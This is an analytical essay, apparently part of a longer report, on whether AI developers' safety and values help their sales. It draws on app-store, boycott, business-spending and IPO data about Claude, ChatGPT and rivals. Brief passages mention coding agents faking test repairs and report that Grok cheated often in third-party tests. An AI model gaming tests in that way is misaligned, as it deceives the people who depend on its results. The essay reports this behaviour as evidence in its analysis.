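Much of the news coverage relied on Sensor Tower's app data, which Lee (2026) published within days in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Each figure below is the US change from the previous day.

| Measure | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Not given | +295% | Not given |
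| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | Not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | Not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads rose by 37% and then 51%, doubling in two days, and its daily users rose by 27% in three days. ChatGPT's downloads fell by 13% on Saturday, but they had risen by 14% on Friday, so they ended only about 1% below Thursday's level.

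A 295% increase means almost four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but Lee doesn't give the number. If one user in 1,000 deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, about four in 1,000 did so that Saturday. If the ordinary figure is one in 10,000, the extra uninstalls would hardly have affected ChatGPT's audience. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can keep using ChatGPT in a browser.

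Lee does give a count for one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and it shows how small the starting number behind a large percentage can be. These reviews rose by 775% on Saturday, doubled on Sunday, and rose by another 480% on Monday to just over 5,000. That implies about 50 reviews on Friday, 430 on Saturday and 860 on Sunday, so the 775% surge was an increase of fewer than 400 reviews.

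Uninstalls also normally vary a lot from day to day. Lee compares the 295% with an average daily increase of 9% over the previous 30 days. If uninstalls had grown by 9% every day, they would have risen thirteenfold in a month, so the average must come mostly from large ups and downs. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 33% fall averages +8% a day but leaves uninstalls where they started. A better measure in the same post is the average level of uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March, which was three times the average over the previous 30 days.

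Another problem is that students and office workers use assistants less on Saturdays, so some of the 13% fall in ChatGPT's daily users would have happened anyway. The right comparison is with other Saturdays. Lee gives some comparisons with "the previous week", but they compare Sunday 1 March with Monday 23 February. ChatGPT's website visits were down 17% on that basis. If Sunday visits are normally 15% below Monday's, the real fall was only about 2%. The same mismatch probably understates Claude's 6% gain in website visits.

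The United States also launched strikes on Iran that Saturday. A war could have kept people away from their usual tasks and made a military contract seem more objectionable than it would have a month earlier.

By Lee's count, ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's after the surge. If 1% of ChatGPT's users, all new to Claude, had added it, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. The dispute could therefore transform Claude's business without doing much harm to OpenAI's.

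### How many people quit

The organizers of the QuitGPT boycott published running totals of participants, but news outlets disagreed about what the totals meant. Common Dreams reported that the campaign had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to cancel their subscriptions or stop using ChatGPT. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) described the same 1.5 million as also including people who had shared messages about the boycott. Someone who reposted a slogan and kept paying OpenAI would count as a participant by that definition.

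Alberto's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* compares a later total of 2.5 million participants with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. Even if every participant had left for good, ChatGPT would have lost fewer than three users in 1,000.

OpenAI could have lost a larger share of its revenue than of its users, because protesters were probably more likely than other users to live in rich countries and pay for a plan. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost 5% of the 50 million subscribers it reported at the time, and $50 million a month. Over a year, that is about 2% of the $30 billion in revenue that Alberto says it was aiming for in 2026. The true loss must have been well below this, since many participants had no subscription to cancel.

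QuitGPT began in January, before OpenAI signed its contract with the Pentagon. MediaPost traces the campaign partly to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's donation to a pro-Trump political committee and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen job applicants. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that 700,000 people had joined when it covered these complaints. The contract gave the campaign far more publicity, but some of the 2.5 million people who joined may have done so because of OpenAI's other conduct.

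### What else was lifting Claude

Claude was rising quickly in the App Store before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. It ranked 124th on 28 January and 42nd just before the Super Bowl in early February, when Anthropic ran commercials mocking OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. By 13 February it had entered the top ten for the first time, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*.

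It isn't clear how much of that gain was left two weeks later. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Claude stayed in the top ten after the commercials. Lee reports that it climbed more than 20 places between 22 February and the following weekend, which would put it below 20th on the 22nd. If Lee's ranking is right, the effect of the Super Bowl had largely worn off, and the dispute explains more of the jump to first place.

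The Super Bowl commercials also appealed to values, and they come closer than the Pentagon dispute to testing product alignment because users notice adverts in the product itself. They are still a poor test because Anthropic was also buying an enormous audience. By Huang's figures, its US advertising spending in the first quarter was nearly 13 times that of a year earlier. A well-made commercial on another subject might have worked as well. To isolate the effect of the message, Anthropic would have had to show the promise about adverts in some regions and a different commercial in others, with equal spending in each.

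Claude was also becoming more useful at the time. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* lists Claude Code, the office assistant Claude Cowork and a feature that lets Claude operate a computer among the reasons people upgraded to paid plans. Anthropic had also recently released a tool for importing memories from another assistant, which made switching easier just as many people were considering it.

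Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series on app use, found that Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using the app, fell from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February, an improvement that began months before the dispute. Apptopia's March brief concluded that Claude's success was "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns", but it had only two days of data from after the government's action. A month later, Tom Grant, the firm's head of research, said that Claude's growth in March looked "like a step function, not a trend line", which is harder to explain by gradual improvement.

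ChatGPT's share of US daily app use had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year to January, mainly to the benefit of Gemini and Grok. In February, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts. Some people attached to the old model may have deleted the app for that reason, but they were too few to explain much, and their anger would not have peaked on the Saturday after the Pentagon deal.

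### Gemini as a yardstick

Difference-in-differences is a standard method for separating the effect of an event from other changes. It takes the change in a product that the event affected and removes the change over the same period in a similar product that it didn't affect. The comparison product stands in for what would have happened without the event. Because Claude was so much smaller than its rivals, it makes sense to compare growth rates:

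effect = (Claude after / Claude before) / (Gemini after / Gemini before)

Google had no part in the dispute, and Lee reports that Gemini's US downloads grew by 9% a day on the Friday and Saturday, or about 19% in total. Claude's downloads grew by a factor of 2.07 over the same two days. Dividing 2.07 by 1.19 gives about 1.74, where 1 would mean no effect. Claude therefore had about 74% more downloads that Saturday than if it had grown at Gemini's rate since Thursday.

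The same method can be applied to whole months, using Apptopia's shares of US daily users among seven chatbot apps.

| App | January 2026 | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | Nearly 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

From February to March, Claude's daily users grew by a factor of 2.67. Gemini's share held steady in a market that grew by 5%, so its users grew by a factor of about 1.05. Claude's growth factor was therefore roughly 2.5 times Gemini's, which looks like a very large effect.

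But the method works only if the two products would have followed parallel paths without the event, and Claude and Gemini were already diverging. Claude's share had already grown more than 2.5-fold from January to February, while Gemini's stayed flat, and nearly all of February came before the government acted. If Claude's share had kept growing at February's rate, it would have reached about 10% in March without any dispute.

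Measuring Claude's gains in percentage points gives a different answer. Claude gained about 2.5 points in February, 6 in March, 3 in April and 4 in May, when it reached roughly 17%. The March gain was almost 3 points above the average for the other three months.

A burst of publicity would produce a sudden jump followed by slower growth. But steady growth in percentage points is an assumption, and a small product that is catching on often grows at a constant percentage rate for a while.

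ChatGPT's figures show no clear break under either assumption. Its share fell by about 3 points in February, another 3 in March and less than 1 in April. If the boycott drove away many daily users, the loss can't be distinguished from a decline that was already under way.

Gemini has other faults as a comparison. Before that weekend, its downloads had been growing by only 2% a day, and some people who left ChatGPT in protest must have gone to it. Gemini's growth therefore includes part of the boycott's effect, so the calculation understates Claude's gain and would overstate ChatGPT's loss. Many Android owners can also use Gemini without downloading anything. With only one comparison product, there is no good way to estimate how much the result could vary by chance.

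Sensor Tower figures in Business Standard show Claude's share of monthly users in India rising from 2.2% in December to 10% in May, while its share in the United States rose from 5% to nearly 14%. The American gain was only about one percentage point larger, even though the Pentagon dispute was domestic news there. This points to causes common to both countries, such as better products. But the dispute made news around the world, and Claude also topped the iPhone charts in Canada, Germany and several other countries, so India was exposed to it too.

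No published study seems to have estimated the episode's effect more carefully. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses the episode and suggests that Anthropic's claim to unite mission and market may be "more real than critical commentators had assumed". It infers this from Claude's place at the top of the App Store and does not test other explanations.

### What was left by autumn

Claude led ChatGPT in daily US downloads only from 1 to 5 March, and ChatGPT was back at the top of the App Store within two weeks. 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived. Uninstalls lasted longer, peaking in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times ChatGPT's average, according to Business Standard.

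ChatGPT uninstalls had probably returned to normal by April. Futurism cites Sensor Tower figures that put them 413% above the previous year's level in March and 132% above it in April. But ChatGPT's weekly audience also grew from 400 million to 900 million in about a year, according to The Decoder. If uninstalls rise in line with the audience, that growth alone would have increased them by 125%, which accounts for nearly all of April's increase and leaves March at a little over twice the normal rate.

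Claude kept far more of its gain than the app rankings suggest. Indagari, a firm that analyses card transactions from about 28 million US consumers, found that the number of people paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the growth continued after a spike in March. But the data also include payments from developers who use Claude in their own software, and they show only the direction of sales, not the total.

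The timing of those payments doesn't suggest that the dispute was the main cause. EMARKETER, using earlier Indagari data, places the steepest rise in new subscribers between late January and the end of February. News of the dispute was already circulating during part of that period, but the Super Bowl commercials and the new products also appeared then. Before any of this, the number of paying US subscribers to Claude had more than tripled in a year, and Gemini's had grown slightly faster, though Gemini had no moral stand to advertise.

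Most newcomers seem to have added Claude to what they already used. Apptopia found that 58% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT in January, rising to 66% by May. If the dispute had mainly led people to replace ChatGPT with Claude, that share should have fallen. Download totals are consistent with this. Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* reports that Claude's monthly US downloads rose by 6.75 million between January and March, while downloads of all chatbot apps together rose by 6.46 million. Rival apps' combined monthly downloads therefore fell by only about 0.3 million.

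ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude still spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days than in the 30 days before, according to Apptopia. In the three other pairings it examined, such as Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in their original app after downloading the second one. Claude is evidently a closer substitute for ChatGPT than most newcomers are, though the ChatGPT users in this comparison had chosen to try it and may already have been losing interest in ChatGPT.

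The growth stopped in the summer. Claude's US daily users in August were 12.4% below their June peak, and its downloads were 57% below March's, according to Apptopia. Daily use across the whole market, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, was also 13.9% below its May peak, so much of Claude's fall may have been seasonal. But in August alone Claude lost 7.0% of its daily users while the market lost 3.4%.

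YipitData's figures, as summarised by Asianet Newsable, also suggest a weakness particular to Claude. Its average daily desktop sessions fell worldwide in July and August. In a US panel built from emailed receipts, Claude added subscribers more slowly and more of them cancelled. ChatGPT regained momentum over the same months, after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models and a product called ChatGPT Work. If customers who came for Anthropic's principles were leaving because a rival had better products, those principles would have attracted them only temporarily. YipitData doesn't separate people who joined during the dispute from those who joined for other reasons, so this is a guess.

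Claude was nonetheless much larger in the autumn than before the dispute. Sensor Tower's third-quarter app figures imply that ChatGPT was roughly 15 times Claude's size, down from 60 times in early March. ChatGPT's lead in US paid subscribers had also narrowed. Claude's US downloads recovered to about 4 million in October, the most since June, according to Head Topics' *Apptopiaデータ分析*.

Seema Shah of Sensor Tower gave Business Standard several reasons for this growth. She cited demand from professionals, researchers and developers, and noted that an unusually large share of Claude's web traffic came from LinkedIn and GitHub, where programmers share code. She also credited Anthropic's advertising and the backlash against OpenAI. This combination fits the evidence better than any single cause. Many people probably discovered Claude sooner because of the dispute, but whether they kept using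 it depended on the product.

### How long other boycotts last

Economists have studied similar episodes in other industries, in which a company takes a public position that some customers admire and others resent. Supporters may respond by buying more, which researchers call a buycott. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) followed 116 such episodes using data from a payment card company that covers about 20% of US consumption. They inferred people's likely views from their donations to political and charitable causes. They estimated what each company would have sold without the episode by combining its own past sales with those of thousands of other firms. They left out its closest competitors, which avoids the main problem with using Gemini as a baseline for Claude.

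In the month after a company took a widely known stance, donors who agreed with the company spent 19% more there and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. Both effects shrank over time but were still visible a year later. Total revenue rose by about 3% in the first month, with no clear change afterwards. These figures are for a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard of, which would have made it the fourth best known of the 116 stances.

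Earlier studies reached mixed results. After a controversy over the food company Goya, sales rose in areas with many likely supporters and did not fall detectably where opponents lived. When Walmart publicly supported tighter gun control, its stores lost more visits in hostile areas than they gained in friendly ones. Surveys have tended to find that controversial stances damage a company's image on average, but Conway and Boxell found a small average gain in sales using card data.

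The card data make it less surprising that the boycott barely showed up in ChatGPT's figures. If a quarter of ChatGPT's users had been as hostile as the opposed donors and had cut their use by 12%, while everyone else's use stayed the same, total use would have fallen by 3%. That would be hard to notice in an app that was already losing about 3 points of market share a month.

Claude's gain was far too large to be an ordinary buycott. Its daily users grew by 167% in March, while the most sympathetic customers in Conway and Boxell's data raised their spending by 19%. The companies in that data were mostly selling more to people who already knew them. So few people used Claude that most of its potential supporters were not yet customers, and it had few hostile customers to lose when Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company". A similar stand would probably do much less for Claude now that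 it is better known.

Subscriptions may also make the effects last longer than they do in shops. A shopper who is angry with a supermarket has to decide every week whether to stay away, whereas someone who has cancelled ChatGPT stays away unless they decide to sign up again. Inertia also helps OpenAI, because a subscriber who disapproves of the Pentagon contract but never gets round to cancelling keeps paying every month.

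## Business customers, governments and investors

A consumer can subscribe to Claude in a minute without asking anyone, but a large company may need agreement from the team that wants the model, the security team, the lawyers and the finance department, any of whom can stop the purchase. Large companies also have more expertise than consumers and more to lose, so if any buyers check for alignment and pay for it, large companies should be among them.

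### How a company buys a model

The security team usually begins by asking where and for how long the supplier stores employees' prompts, who can read them, and whether the supplier uses them for training. These questions concern the supplier's conduct, not the model's behaviour.

The department that wants a model then tests several on its own work. A software team might give each one 200 bugs that its programmers have already fixed, then count the good repairs, the faked ones and the hours engineers spent checking. This measures the kind of alignment that benefits the buyer. It also makes the maker's reputation less important, because the team no longer has to guess how each model will handle its work.

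Companies may also have to pay for their chatbots' mistakes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The sum was small, but a company that expects similar rulings has a financial reason to want an accurate chatbot.

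A contract can shift some of this risk back to the supplier, which may promise to cover copyright claims, for example. But suppliers normally cap their liability, and insurance also has limits. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

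Safety is often a pass-or-fail requirement in this process, so a supplier can lose every contract by failing a review but gain very little by exceeding the standard. Suppose four equally good suppliers would each win 25 of 100 contracts, but every buyer's security team rejects the same one. The other three then win about 33 each, however far they exceed the standard. Surveys can understate safety's importance because buyers who shortlist only acceptable suppliers will truthfully say that they chose on performance or price.

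### The reasons buyers give

Two venture capital firms publish the best-known surveys of business buyers, and both invest in the companies they rank. Menlo Ventures is a major investor in Anthropic and runs a fund with it, while a16z has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral.

In mid-2025 Menlo found that companies tended to move to whichever model performed best, even as older models became much cheaper. A16z's survey of 100 chief information officers that year found that security and cost had moved closer to accuracy and reliability in importance when choosing a model. Performance therefore seems to matter most, followed by security and price.

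"Security" in these surveys mostly means protecting the customer's own data. It overlaps with alignment where a model resists attackers' hidden instructions, but it has little to do with whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon. Neither firm published a ranking for that wider kind of safety, so its importance to buyers is unknown, though probably small.

An Anthropic information sheet for business buyers presents the company's safety research as a way to keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises". This argument can appeal to customers who care only about reliability.

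The two investors' surveys rank different companies first, but both could be right because one estimated spending and the other counted customers. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had 40% of companies' spending on model APIs at the end of 2025, compared with 27% for OpenAI. In January 2026, a16z reported that 78% of the companies it surveyed regularly used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's. Each investor had put money into the company its survey ranked first.

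Whalesbook's *Anthropic Prioritizes Safety, Leads Enterprise AI Race* gives the same spending shares as Menlo. Its headline suggests a link between safety and sales, but the article attributes Anthropic's lead to companies using Claude for office work and programming. It puts Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54%, compared with 21% for OpenAI.

### What businesses pay for

Ramp provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, so it can see what its customers buy. Each month its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes the share of Ramp's customers that pay each AI company.

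| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* has the earliest figures. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) covers April, the first month Anthropic led. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) has the latest figures.

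Anthropic gained about 1.7 percentage points a month up to January, 5 a month from January to April and 1.7 a month after that. Its fastest growth coincided with the Pentagon dispute, but growth had begun to accelerate earlier. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reported a gain of 2.8 points in January, a month before the government acted.

OpenAI lost 2.9 points in April, more than a month after it signed its Pentagon contract. Some companies may have taken that long to cancel on principle, but by October OpenAI had gained back more than it lost.

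Ramp's index measures how many businesses pay for AI, but The Decoder points out that it doesn't measure how much they spend or how much they use it. Ramp's customers are mostly American and are not a random sample of all businesses, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) repeated the September figure as more than half of "all businesses".

Most of Anthropic's early gains didn't come from companies abandoning OpenAI. Kharazian found that 16% of businesses paid both companies in January, up from 8% a year earlier, and that these businesses made up 82% of Anthropic's customers. Kharazian suggested that different teams might prefer different models, or that companies were trying Anthropic and would eventually choose one provider, in which case the overlap would shrink.

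The overlap had grown by October. The two suppliers' shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of businesses paid both. A company that buys from both does not have to decide whose values it prefers.

Counting customers also gives a small consultancy the same weight as a technology firm that spends millions. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. The median business in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median business overall. Anthropic's sales therefore depend heavily on what a small group of technology, finance and technical services firms want.

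### Coding, reliability or reputation

Those firms mostly want help with software. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Reuters also credited Anthropic's growth particularly to its coding agent, Claude Code, in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*.

Anthropic's figures suggest that much of its revenue growth came from existing customers using Claude more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier spent roughly nine times as much, even after counting those who left. Anthropic says its total third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier. Roughly three-quarters of current revenue therefore came from businesses that had chosen Claude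 before the Pentagon dispute made Anthropic famous. A good reputation may have won some of them originally, but the ninefold increase in use is easier to explain by coding agents, which can work for hours on one request.

The timing of a slowdown also suggests that product quality affected sales. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from about 140% in the second, a figure inferred from its half-year and third-quarter results. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, attributed the weaker quarter partly to Claude models falling behind in practical quality while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He expected a recovery after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October, though Kharazian found that Ramp's customers increased their spending on its models by only 0.5% that month. Ramp's sample may miss much of what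 drives Anthropic's total revenue.

Reliability is harder to separate from coding ability. An agent that follows instructions and doesn't fake its tests writes better software, so part of the 72% could count as a payment for alignment. But companies don't seem to value that kind of reliability above everything else. SpaceXAI was the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data, even though its Grok model cheated often in Gray Swan's tests. The share of businesses paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%, which Kharazian credits to a strong coding product and a popular agent. It is still far smaller than its two main rivals, so some companies may be avoiding it.

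Reputation should matter most when a model talks to the public under a company's name. Customer service and support rose from 0.8% of classified spending in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects cheaper, faster models to suit these buyers better than the most capable ones. If that happens, the companies that an embarrassing answer would hurt most will be among the lowest spenders on avoiding one. They may reasonably think that a cheap model is safe enough for routine questions, such as those about late parcels.

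Price limits how much companies can earn from any of these advantages. In May, Kharazian judged in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that OpenAI's coding agent did the same tasks more cheaply and that companies could switch with minimal effort. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that many businesses were still sensitive to price and that cheaper Chinese models appealed to them for some tasks, but that these models had not yet visibly reduced OpenAI's or Anthropic's adoption.

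Coding ability is therefore the best explanation of Anthropic's business growth, though reliability also contributed an unknown amount. Reputation probably helped more with getting onto shortlists. Department-level data for each supplier would help test the coding explanation. If Claude's lead were as large in legal and finance departments as in engineering, coding could not fully explain the growth.

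### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares in the United States can face lawsuits if its prospectus misleads investors about something important, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful in its October filing than in a commercial. But lawyers fill the risk section with everything that might go wrong, because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over. A risk's inclusion is therefore little evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks it is. Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

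Anthropic's founders told investors that it was a deeply values-driven organisation, and the company courts business customers by emphasising safety, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned that mishandling safety could damage its brand and results, and that competitors might not take similar precautions.

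Anthropic also doesn't fully control its own reputation. It warned that a serious incident involving any leading AI company could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. If customers blame all AI companies for one company's accident, a careful company bears some of the harm from its rivals' carelessness and benefits less from its own caution.

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that profit isn't the company's only legal aim. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the directors, while a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. These arrangements might let Anthropic accept a loss for the sake of safety when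 ordinary shareholders would resist it. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus still played down how much the company was willing to give up.

Anthropic told investors that holding to its limits on weapons and surveillance had cost it revenue, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million of its contract in a single year, that would have been about 0.6% of the $35 billion Anthropic earned in the 12 months to September.

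The "supply-chain risk" label threatened much more, because it also gave military contractors a reason to drop Claude. In March, during Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, its finance chief estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, though the company had reason to stress the damage because it was seeking a court's protection. Anthropic later earned $33.2 billion in nine months, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. It might have earned more without the label, but any loss was much smaller than the growth from other causes.

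The prospectus also connects the business market to the consumer market. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic describes individual users as people who discover Claude for themselves and then press for it at work. A consumer who joined because of the Pentagon dispute could therefore lead to a company contract months later, though Anthropic hasn't published figures showing how often this happens. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. SpaceX makes Grok and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, so neither seems to have chosen Claude mainly out of admiration for Anthropic.

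### A safeguard that customers disliked

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to detect new kinds of cyberattack, some of which only become visible across many conversations. This would mostly benefit the attackers' potential victims, but law firms and banks that had expected Anthropic to keep none of their data lost some privacy.

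Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's admission that its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. In August, OpenAI instead announced a zero-retention option, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Within weeks, Anthropic promised to replace its policy. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Kate Jensen said Anthropic had spent hundreds of hours working on a replacement with customers.

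An early version arrived in late November. Customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans it for signs of an attack. If it finds any, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but only the customer can read the conversations. This preserves much of the safeguard and burdens honest customers less, but it is weaker against dishonest ones because Anthropic can no longer read the evidence itself.

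Mowshowitz listed the retention rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter. The rule applied throughout that quarter, but the weaker models, OpenAI's improvement and a possible seasonal lull also fit the timing. Company-wide revenue isn't enough to separate their effects.

Anthropic could get closer to an answer because the new system is reaching customers in stages and the latest Opus model never had the rule. If the rule had been driving customers away from Fable, those who received the new system early should have moved from Opus to Fable sooner than similar customers still waiting for it. Anthropic could use the difference to estimate how much business it lost because of the rule. Customers' complaints already show that they noticed this safeguard, whereas most safeguards against misuse go unnoticed.

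### Governments as buyers

A government can write its values into its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It required agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that models should not favour. One of its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, apparently Gemini.

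Under the order, suppliers mostly had to provide information. They could comply by disclosing the instructions they give a model, its specifications and their test results, without handing over its weights. A supplier whose product failed to comply could lose the contract and have to pay for the product's removal. The order made exceptions for national security systems.

The public also likes neutrality, so a company could meet the order's stated aim and please many other customers. But somebody has to decide what is neutral, and a supplier will be tempted to guess what the officials in charge would like to read. That guess could easily be wrong, since Americans saw even Grok's answers as left-leaning.

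The federal government has shown less concern with values in its purchases than in the order. The Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI on 14 July 2025, less than a week after xAI's Grok had praised Hitler and nine days before Trump signed the order. Officials had presumably negotiated the contract earlier, but they didn't postpone it. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year. An agency could accept both offers at that price, so its choice wouldn't show what it would pay for either company's values.

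The government's demand to use AI for any lawful purpose had larger consequences. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to require that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In March the agency that handles much of the government's civilian purchasing proposed a similar term. A buyer with this preference would pay less for a model whose maker limits its use, or refuse to buy it.

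Here the two kinds of value alignment conflict. The Pentagon wanted a product that matched its values as the user, while Anthropic wanted one that kept to the values it had stated as the maker. If a customer objects to the limits themselves, a company can't fully satisfy it by keeping to them more reliably.

A policy that loses an AI supplier business at the Pentagon might win it business with other governments, such as California's. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop certifications in which AI suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. He also prepared the state to make its own judgement about companies that the federal government had labelled a risk.

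A government can also influence private buyers by making a supplier look risky. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Companies that had built software on those models had to find a substitute at once. The most careful buyers might choose a supplier in less conflict with the government, or keep a second one ready. Either way, Anthropic would lose some sales, even among buyers who agreed with its position.

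### What the share price can show

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, the company announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks bought (Anthropic, 2026). The shares sold for about $93.5 billion in total.

| Date, 2026 | Share price | Which price |
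|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83.00 | Offer |
| 19 November | $115.10 | Highest during first day |
| 25 November | $73.85 | Lowest so far |
| 27 November | $91.88 | Close |
| 30 November | $106.45 | Close |
| 3 December | $121.04 | Close |
| 4 December | $126.00 | Close |

By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were 52% above the offer price and the company was worth about $1.66 trillion. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the early high and low share prices, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* gives the two December prices.

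None of these prices isolates the value investors place on alignment, because they also reflect Claude's coding ability, Anthropic's revenue growth, its commitments to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, and its founders' control. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public benefit status. Others might pay more because they think careful companies last longer. To measure either effect, an analyst would need to compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had no public purpose.

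Revenue explains much of Anthropic's value, apart from any effect of alignment. In May private investors valued the company at $965 billion, 20.5 times its annualised revenue, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The December value is also about 20.5 times the annualised revenue Anthropic reported for the end of October. The two multiples match so closely partly by luck, since revenue had probably grown again by December and the share price moves by several percent a day. But investors did not obviously pay more for each dollar of revenue after nine months in which Anthropic's principles had been front-page news.

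Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German stock report, says that investors read the delay as a sign of strength, but it also reports that Anthropic was joining the MSCI share indexes, which forces some funds to buy, and that an analyst had predicted strong revenue growth. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* describes the delay as neutral news and the revenue and index news as positive.

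AI shares in general were also recovering. *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy at $121?* (finanzen.at, 2026) links the rally to Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of Nvidia on 23 November. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, since Anthropic's shares reached their lowest price two days later, but it is another reason not to credit the delay with the recovery.

Economists use event studies to separate such causes. They first use a long run of ordinary days, often 100 or more, to estimate how a share usually moves with the market. On the day of the event, they calculate the abnormal return:

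abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and *b* is how strongly the share responds when the market moves. If *a* is zero, *b* is 1.5 and other AI shares rose by 3% on 30 November, Anthropic should have risen by 4.5% anyway, leaving an abnormal return of 11.4%. If its price often moves by 6% a day for no identifiable reason, the abnormal return would have to reach about 12% to rule out chance by the usual standard, so 11.4% would fall just short.

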